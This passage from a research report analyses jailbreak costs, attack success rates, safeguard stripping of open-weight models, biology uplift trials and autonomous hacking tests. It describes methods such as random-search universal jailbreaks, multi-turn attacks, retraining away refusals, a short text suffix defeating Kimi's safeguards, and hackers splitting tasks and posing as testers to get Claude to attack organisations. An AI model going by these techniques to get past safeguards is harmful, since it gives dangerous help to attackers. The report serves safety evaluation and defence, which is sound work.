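These prices are what FAR.AI spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, and a different measure changes them a lot. The team also modelled an attacker who wants just one jailbreak, screens each candidate cheaply and then confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests. By that measure, a cyber jailbreak for Grok cost $206. Cyber had been Grok's cheapest topic, but it became the most expensive of the four in which the random search found any jailbreaks. Both measures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. An amateur starting from nothing would have to build something similar or search by hand. But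 a few hundred dollars is very little money for anyone planning a serious attack.

The grading probably made the weaker models look somewhat safer than they were. An AI system graded the answers, and FAR.AI checked its grades against human judgements of 600 responses. The AI grader missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2% of the failed attempts as successes. FAR.AI checked only whether the answers were relevant, specific and detailed enough for an expert to assess, not whether they were correct, so the test can't show how much the answers would help anyone.

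### What a clean result leaves open

FAR.AI estimates that if a universal jailbreak exists for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, finding it with this method would probably cost more than $14,000. The estimate uses a rule of thumb for events that never occur in a sample. If one in 333 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still include no working ones about 5% of the time. With 100 million possible combinations, a rate of one in 333 would mean about 300,000 working jailbreaks.

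FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, which change based on the model's responses. They cost more to run, and the *AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. So the two clean results are compatible with AISI's record of breaking every system. AISI's experts could spend hours inventing a new attack for one model, whereas FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance. For example, Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak only a month before FAR.AI's test, though its safeguards may have changed in between.

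The results by topic fit AISI's findings. The random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, including the two weak ones. FAR.AI also sent each model the dangerous requests without a jailbreak. Google's system rejected at least 97% of the biology requests before Gemini wrote anything, but none of those about explosives or cyberattacks at that stage. Grok's system rejected over 80% of the biology requests and none about explosives or cyberattacks. Gemini and Grok themselves still refused nearly all the explosives and cyberattack requests, but once a jailbreak had defeated their refusal training, there was less to stop it.

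FAR.AI turned its test into a minimum standard for safeguards. To meet it, a developer must ensure that no known or easily discoverable attack of these kinds can reliably make the model give dangerous help. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure. But a developer whose model fails can't claim that the problem is unsolved, because other companies already use the missing protection in their products.

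The differences in how well models resist attacks matter for step 2, the claim that safeguards cannot reliably prevent harmful use. Someone whom Claude refuses can try Grok, so for harms that either model could help with, protection is only as strong as the model that is easier to jailbreak. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models still give defenders time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available. But defenders gain very little time if a poorly defended model is nearly as capable.

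### A claimed jailbreak for every leading model

Also in July 2026, the pseudonymous jailbreaker "Pliny the Liberator" claimed to have a jailbreak for all the leading models. This claim and FAR.AI's results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. FAR.AI tried a tiny fraction of the possible combinations and no adaptive attacks. A technique could also get some forbidden answers from every model while getting answers to far fewer than 75% of the dangerous requests on any topic.

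The claim remains unsettled. Examples of forbidden answers would show that the safeguards had failed at least once, but not how often the technique works or whether the answers are useful. To find out, someone would have to try the technique on a fixed set of dangerous questions and grade the answers.

It is also hard for outsiders to get a finding like this resolved. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says some people may not dare to report what they find, because trying to get harmful output breaks developers' rules and the legal protections for security researchers may not clearly apply. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, finds that developers dispute how severe a problem is, choose their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act.

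### From one attempt to fifty

Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models, measures a model's break rate, or how often a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a break rate of 1.4% for help with chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. In a public challenge with 24 models that month, break rates ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

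These rates measure how often individual attacks succeed. A model could have a 1.4% break rate and no universal jailbreak if each successful attack worked on only one or two questions.

A rate of 1.4% sounds low, but attackers can try again. If p is the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51%. At 2.9% per attempt it is about 77%, and at 5.7% about 95%. By this estimate, an attacker could probably get past even a very good safeguard in an afternoon.

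Real attempts are not independent, though, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. Suppose that 14 attacks out of 1,000 always work on a model and the other 986 never do, which gives a break rate of 1.4%. Someone who picks one attack at random and repeats it 50 times still has only a 1.4% chance of success, while trying 50 different attacks raises the chance to about 51%. Anyone who has read on a forum which 14 work will succeed on the first try.

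Evidence suggests that simply repeating a request achieves little. FAR.AI sent each of its 360 dangerous requests ten times without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Small variations on a technique may not add much either. In one of its cost estimates, FAR.AI counts ten minor variations on the same technique as one working idea, because an attacker would have more trouble finding that idea than finding one of ten different ones.

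Persistence often works better when the attacker can build on earlier replies. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares single-message attacks with attacks over several turns on 15 models. The success rate rose from 2.2% with a single message to 11.2% over several turns on Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.7% to 24.7% on GPT-5.4. Three Amazon models, however, were harder to break over several turns. Developers can also respond to persistence, and may close an account well before the fiftieth attempt.

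A model's break rate can change with its settings and over time. Cisco found that multi-turn attacks on one Grok model succeeded 45 percentage points less often when its reasoning mode was on. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports safeguard scores that change from one day to the next, apparently because developers keep adjusting the systems around their models, so a break rate measured in November may be wrong for the same model in December. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report results for each major way they offer a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

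The attacker's skill probably matters most. Gray Swan counted 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people across 26 models, a success rate of 2.8% and an average of about 1,260 attempts per person. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, anyone who made that many would almost certainly succeed at least once, but only 1,179 of the participants (26%) ever succeeded. Many of the others may have given up after a few tries, but those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each.

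## Attack tests on models anyone can download

The classifiers and account bans that protect a commercial model work only because the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer without the classifiers, and the developer can't see their requests or cut them off.

They can also retrain the model until it stops refusing. Each retraining step adjusts the weights slightly after a batch of examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had consistently undone earlier defences against retraining within several hundred steps or fewer. People without the skill to retrain a model can use a copy that somebody else has altered. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI, calls such models "abliterated".

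Retraining can strip safeguards from closed models too. *Illusory Safety* (2025), a FAR.AI study, showed this for models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers retrain. A company can stop offering that service, just as Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5, but no one can take back copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

### Fifteen minutes' work

In May 2026 FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every harmful request that the team made directly. But Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that attacks on the model succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area they tried, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

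They used three attacks, none of which required advanced knowledge of machine learning. One took about 15 minutes and succeeded 100% of the time. Someone had shared it on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked on the new one without changes. The other two took 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas Claude Opus 4 had lost much of its accuracy in Anthropic's tests.

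The team attacked the model through DeepSeek's own online service, where DeepSeek could have used a classifier to block a jailbreak that was already public. So the result is evidence about DeepSeek's effort as much as about open-weight models in general. But fixing the service would not fix the copies that people had already downloaded.

FAR.AI got much the same result in November with Kimi K3.1 Pro, from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests made directly, but with up to 99.4% when they added the same short piece of text to each request. Testing with direct requests alone would have made both companies' models look nearly perfect. The attack requires a kind of control over the model that anyone running their own copy has, but that a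 company can withhold from users of its own service.

Testers sometimes got models to attempt hacking tasks without a jailbreak. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the previous Kimi model, K3. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking a simulated company network or from trying to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

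### How far open models trail

How much these failures matter depends on what open models can do. In summer 2026, AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI finds the closed model that performs about as well as a given open one, then counts the months between their releases. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks, on which GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives this comparison less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated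 the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

Other estimates are in the same range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's figure of 5.7 months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, compares the newer GLM-5.3 with closed models. Estimates of general ability vary more. CAISI put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 8 months behind in April, while *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind in December. AISI warns against applying its cyber estimate to other abilities, so that estimate is a poor guide to how far behind open models are on biological weapons.

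A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability, because closed models sometimes improve suddenly. In April 2026, AISI saw two closed models make some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured. Three months later, it tested Kimi K3 with CAISI, and K3 could not take full control of the target in any of 41 exploit tasks. The best closed models did so in 20 on average. K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it in six and seven.

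### What a perfect safeguard would buy

Suppose a company releases a closed model with perfect safeguards, and somebody releases an equally capable open model six months later. Criminals then get those capabilities after six months instead of immediately, and no safeguards on the closed model could make that delay longer.

An imperfect safeguard may keep most of this benefit. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak two months into a 26-week delay and the company fixes it a week later, criminals get one week of early access, and the safeguard still keeps them out for the other 25. Each more capable model also starts a new delay, though it lasts only 4 to 7 months, so defenders have to use it quickly.

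The calculation depends on an equally able open model following, which might not happen if companies stopped releasing their best models openly or governments banned such releases. The American government debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

People can use the largest open models without owning the hardware to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, as much as almost 90 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. But people can pay a hosting company to run an open model for them. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at attacking a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hosting companies could add their own classifiers, but an attacker would look for a company that hadn't.

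### The weakest model that is good enough

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". If a model that is easier to jailbreak could help with the same crime, Anthropic could double the effort needed to jailbreak Claude without making the crime any harder. Open models reduce the minimum effort further, since a published jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 15 minutes.

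This argument needs a qualification, because the model also has to be capable enough for the task. Almost any model can write a scam email, so strong safeguards on the best models do little to prevent scams. In July 2026, however, the best closed models could complete the hardest exploits and Kimi K3 could not, so the safeguards that mattered for those exploits were the ones on the closed models.

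Jobs move from the second group to the first as open models improve, and this can happen fast. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro, released about three months later, solved 81%.

The argument also depends on attackers looking for a model that will help them. Some people will use the chatbot they already have, and a refusal may put them off. Safeguards on popular models are therefore of some use even against crimes that an open model could help with, though they do little against an organised group.

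### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so retraining can quickly restore access to it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid this by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model would never learn it.

Their filter has two stages. The first searches every document for terms common in papers relevant to biological weapons. About 92% of documents contain too few of these terms to raise concern, so they stay in the training data. A small classifier then checks the remaining 8% and removes the documents it labels dangerous. The filtering adds less than 1% to the computation needed for training. A cruder version skips the classifier and removes the whole 8%.

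The researchers trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data, and gave them multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. The standard set of questions was a poor test, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer correctly from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. On this version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

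The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much retraining as earlier defences had withstood. One earlier defence, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It failed quickly even when the team retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

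This is impressive, but the attack took only 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rented for $3 an hour. A well-funded group could retrain for much longer, though it would also have to collect enough of the right text. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the questions tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to make anything.

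A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a summary of the relevant paper with each question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood retraining and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find the information with a search tool, a person could search for it too, so the model may add little. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a novice who has found twenty papers and needs a model to explain how they fit together.

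Moonshot has since tried something similar to limit hacking ability in a model over 400 times as large. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got better at writing exploits as the company trained it more. Moonshot removed security-related data from two later stages of training but kept the general coding tasks. On Moonshot's test of real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the removal. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

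Filtering may work better for biology than for hacking. Facts about dangerous viruses appear in specialised documents that a filter can find, but hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have. Moonshot also filtered only the later stages of training, while O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start, so Moonshot's result doesn't show how well thorough filtering would work.

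### The case for releasing weights

Open models have benefits. AISI notes that users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their needs and rely on a version that the developer can't change or discontinue. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava plants using a model that runs on their phones without a signal. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

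Moonshot argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Some of these teams can't send private code to an outside company, so a closed model would be little use to them. However, open release gives attackers the same abilities at the same time. A closed developer can instead use trusted access to give vetted defenders a head start, but this leaves out people who can't pass the vetting.

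Another argument for release is that only the risk a model adds beyond existing tools should count. By this standard, Kimi K3.1 Pro looks fairly harmless. DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test, so K3.1 Pro may add little for a hacker who can get V4.1-Flash. Moonshot also says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that it doesn't want open models to extend the limits of AI hacking.

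Comparing a release with existing tools is the right approach, but the comparison should include only tools that hackers can use. A closed model that reliably refuses to help with hacking is not one of them. An open model could therefore add a lot of risk even if it is less capable than every leading closed model.

Small increases in risk can also add up. On ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing, Kimi K3 scored only 8 points higher than GLM-5.2 (32% against 24%). If each developer compares its model with the latest open release, every model in a series could add an acceptable amount of risk, yet the total could be large. Comparing every release with the tools available in one fixed year would show that total.

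## Experiments on how much a jailbroken model helps

To test step 3 of the argument, that a model gives real help to someone who has bypassed its safeguards, researchers run uplift trials.

As in a drug trial, researchers assign volunteers at random to one of two groups and give everyone the same task. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the control group has only the internet. Without random assignment, the most able or motivated people might choose the models, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the models from the effect of the people. The control group matters because people can already learn a great deal of biology from the internet. The researchers also decide in advance what counts as success, and ideally the graders don't know which group produced the work.

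Researchers report the results as a risk ratio or an odds ratio. Suppose 30% of the people with a model succeed and 10% of the control group do. The risk ratio is 30 ÷ 10, or 3. The odds ratio compares successes with failures in each group, so it is (30 ÷ 70) ÷ (10 ÷ 90), or about 3.9. Both are correct, but the odds ratio is larger whenever the model helps, and readers often mistake it for the risk ratio. Each estimate has an interval, which gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with the model making no difference.

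### The trials of 2024

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, asked 36 people to plan a biological attack, some with one of two language models and some with only the internet. The plans scored slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI ran a larger trial that year with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. With GPT-4, the experts' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but these differences weren't significant either.

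Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are so old. RAND's participants used models with their safeguards on, and refusals hindered them, so a null result could mean either that the models had little relevant knowledge or that the safeguards worked. OpenAI instead gave its participants a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards, which comes closer to measuring what an attacker could do after a perfect jailbreak.

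### Novices on paper

AISI found a much larger effect with newer models. It asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high (interval 2.8 to 7.9) for those who used models as for those with the internet alone. AISI scores protocols out of 10, and a score below 5 means something essential is missing. Its staff tested some protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were realistic.

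The importance of 4.7 times the odds depends on how well the control group did. If 10% of the control group wrote a feasible protocol, about 34% of the people with models did. If 50% of the control group did, that share would be about 82%, a far smaller relative gain.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested a wider range of written and computer-based work. The team came mainly from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one coding task each, either with models or without.

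Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe this odds ratio as "4.16× more accurate", but accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%, a factor of about 3.5.

On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, models raised the novices' score from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and they still outscored novices with models on molecular biology, 32.5% to 25.3%.

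Ten people is a very small group to base most of the written results on. Alternating lets researchers compare each person with themselves, so differences in ability between people matter less. But hundreds of answers from ten people are weaker evidence than the same number from hundreds of people, because one unusually good user of AI can shift the average a lot.

The models gave no advantage on a long virology design problem, where novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper that the problem was based on, and they suspect that this removed the hardest part, which was finding the right paper. If so, models may help novices largely by finding the right information. But this test was the least reliable of the eight, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

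Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. They conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations. That conclusion is too strong, because the participants were answering test questions, many of which a model might answer for any student without a jailbreak. The finding does show that a person can learn a lot of relevant biology without asking for anything that a safeguard would block.

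### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, points out that this did not show whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they could not do without it. Earlier hands-on trials had involved ten people or fewer, or had been very short. So in the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

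The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson on using language models, but nobody taught them any biology. The staff gave them goals without instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

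The tasks modelled how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. They involved a virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. The models had their safety classifiers switched off. Staff mixed the two groups' samples before grading, so the graders couldn't tell which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

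The interval is so wide because the work was much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate the control group actually achieved, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, so it can't rule out an effect that large.

Other measures suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they typically succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, more people with models than without had completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who get ahead early in a task tend to stay ahead.

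Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it less convincing than the measure they had registered in advance. Still, it is probably the best single estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped novices in a laboratory, and it suggests a modest benefit.

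Active Site made the work easier than a real attempt would be. It supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the process into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry out the whole project. A terrorist would also have to obtain a dangerous virus or its components without getting caught. But participants couldn't study the tasks outside the sessions, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph to one. People with newer models and more practice might do considerably better.

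Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift, an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely. They evidently thought that laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles. But they had also predicted that 12% of novices in the control group and 27% of those with models would complete the core tasks in the original trial, far more than did, so their judgement about outbreaks deserves some caution too.

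### Why paper and laboratory disagree

A novice can do well on a written task by copying a good answer from a model. In a laboratory, they also have to handle equipment, keep samples free of contamination and judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Scientists usually learn these skills by watching someone else. Participants in both groups of Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation.

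Written tests also leave out some of what a novice has to do. An expert has written the question, so it includes the technical terms and the facts that matter. A novice whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, work out which details are relevant and describe them to the model. If the answer is wrong, they may not realise it. When participants asked for help assembling DNA, models frequently gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models ordered their first materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to order the right ones.

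Part of the disagreement may be statistical. Suppose that models triple the share of novices who can plan a project properly, from 20% to 60%, but only one in ten of those with a proper plan can carry it out. The share who complete the project then rises from 2% to 6%. In groups of 76, that would mean one or two successes against four or five, a difference that a trial would usually fail to distinguish from luck. Tests of planning could therefore show a large effect while laboratory trials show an unclear one, and both could be accurate.

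People may also get more out of models as they learn to use them. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone scored 49.2% on molecular biology, almost twice the score of novices who had access to models. The novices must often have ignored or altered good answers. They would have scored better by trusting the models more, but in Active Site's laboratory, trusting the models more would have led novices to order the wrong DNA.

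The evidence is mixed on whether people who use a model more are more likely to succeed. AISI reports that in its laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success at growing cells. Neither comparison is randomized, since participants chose how much to ask. People may ask more because they are motivated or because they are stuck.

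### People who already know biology

Most of these trials study novices because novices are so numerous. But a trained biologist already has the laboratory skills that Active Site's participants lacked, and can spot a model's wrong answers. So models may make experts dangerous before novices, even if experts gain relatively less.

In a 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with 33 participants, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological attack. They averaged 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, though graders judged none of the plans fully workable. This is a clearer gain than OpenAI found among experts in 2024, but a written test can't measure how much the models would help the same people in a laboratory.

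Trials in which people chat with a model may also be falling out of date. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that can do some biological design work on their own. Experts can use them to test far more designs than before. A novice who gives an agent a goal doesn't have to know which question to ask next, so agents could remove one of the obstacles that held back Active Site's participants. The novice would still need the manual skill to do the lab work.

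### A simulated company network

A computer attack requires no physical work, so an agent may be able to carry out all of it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports the most impressive test of this kind so far. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it without deliberately planting a way to break in.

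Each model started on a computer with access to the network but no login details for it, and had to take administrative control of the Windows machines in the research division without further help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault stopped its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

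Twelve successes in a row leave some doubt about the exact success rate, since a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of achieving them. But the improvement is very large. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models researched the network's software, ran experiments on it and built or repaired their own tools.

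The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding to them. During a 15-hour attack, a security team might notice strange traffic, disconnect the machine it came from and reset passwords, and the model would then have to start again or find a way to stay hidden. AISI did not test whether the models could do either. The result is therefore most worrying for organisations that have nobody on watch at night, and is much weaker evidence about the risk to a bank with a round-the-clock security team.

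AISI also made a mistake in setting up the network. It had intended the models to break into the company's outward-facing computers first and work inwards, but a misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as internal and reach protected systems directly. The test therefore shows what the models could do once they could reach those systems, as a real attacker might by stealing an employee's password, but not whether they could have got through the outer defences. The models still had to exploit the router's fault, and real companies misconfigure routers too.

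Some other features made the attack easier. AISI had turned off a Windows protection for stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. But the network was also small and tidy, with no real employees to trick and none of the forgotten old machines that often give attackers a way in. AISI thinks that a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved its results.

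Tests on real products have more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges in a set using real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

AISI's test had no control group and did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. They would probably help a novice enormously, since someone who doesn't know how to break into a network could type in a goal and pay $168. A professional hacker might have succeeded anyway, so the benefit would be the time and money saved. Only a trial with professionals could measure that.

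Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. A week earlier, however, it had said that the AI tools used in real attacks gave typical attackers no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

### When the jailbreak makes the answer worse

AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for this test, and Active Site used models without classifiers. A real attacker on a commercial service has to get past the safeguards with a jailbreak, which can make the model's answers worse. For example, if the attacker disguises a question in code, the model has to decode the question as well as answer it. Researchers call this loss of quality the "jailbreak tax", an idea that Nikolić and colleagues helped establish in 2025. If the tax is high, a trial with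 an unguarded model overestimates how much help an attacker would get.

Jailbreaking substantially reduced Claude Opus 4's performance in Anthropic's tests, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that the loss can be small. Jailbreaks reduced the performance of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 by an average of 33.1%, but that of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 by only 7.7%.

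If a model normally answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a 33.1% loss leaves about 60 correct answers and a 7.7% loss leaves about 83. A novice who can't tell the good answers from the bad would find the model nearly useless for a long project after the larger loss, but only slightly less useful than an unguarded model after the smaller one. The tax therefore gives the least protection on the most capable models, where protection matters most, so developers can't rely on it to keep a jailbroken model from helping.

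In a long cyberattack, keeping the jailbreak working may be a bigger problem for the attacker than the quality of the answers. GPT-6.2 Astra typically processed 73.1 million tokens in each run on AISI's network, which would give a developer's monitoring many chances to detect the misuse. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker who knew a technique that worked every time could complete the attack unless OpenAI closed the account first.

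That obstacle may not last long. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking, criminals will soon be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra and run it for 15 hours with nobody monitoring it.

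## Recorded misuse of deployed models

Step 4 of the argument, that harm is already happening or is near, depends on what people have done with AI models. Most of the public evidence comes from developers' reports on accounts they have banned, and the rest from police, courts and journalists.

The records of misuse contain plenty of harm, but how much they show about jailbreaks depends on how each offender got help. Some jailbroke a model, while others made requests that looked innocent, asked for something that no safeguard covered, or used a model that anyone can download.

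### Hackers who claimed to be testers

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful break-ins.

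The group had built software that gave Claude one small task at a time, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. This was a jailbreak, since the false story got Claude to attack real organisations, which Anthropic had trained it not to do. The jailbreak worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

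Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

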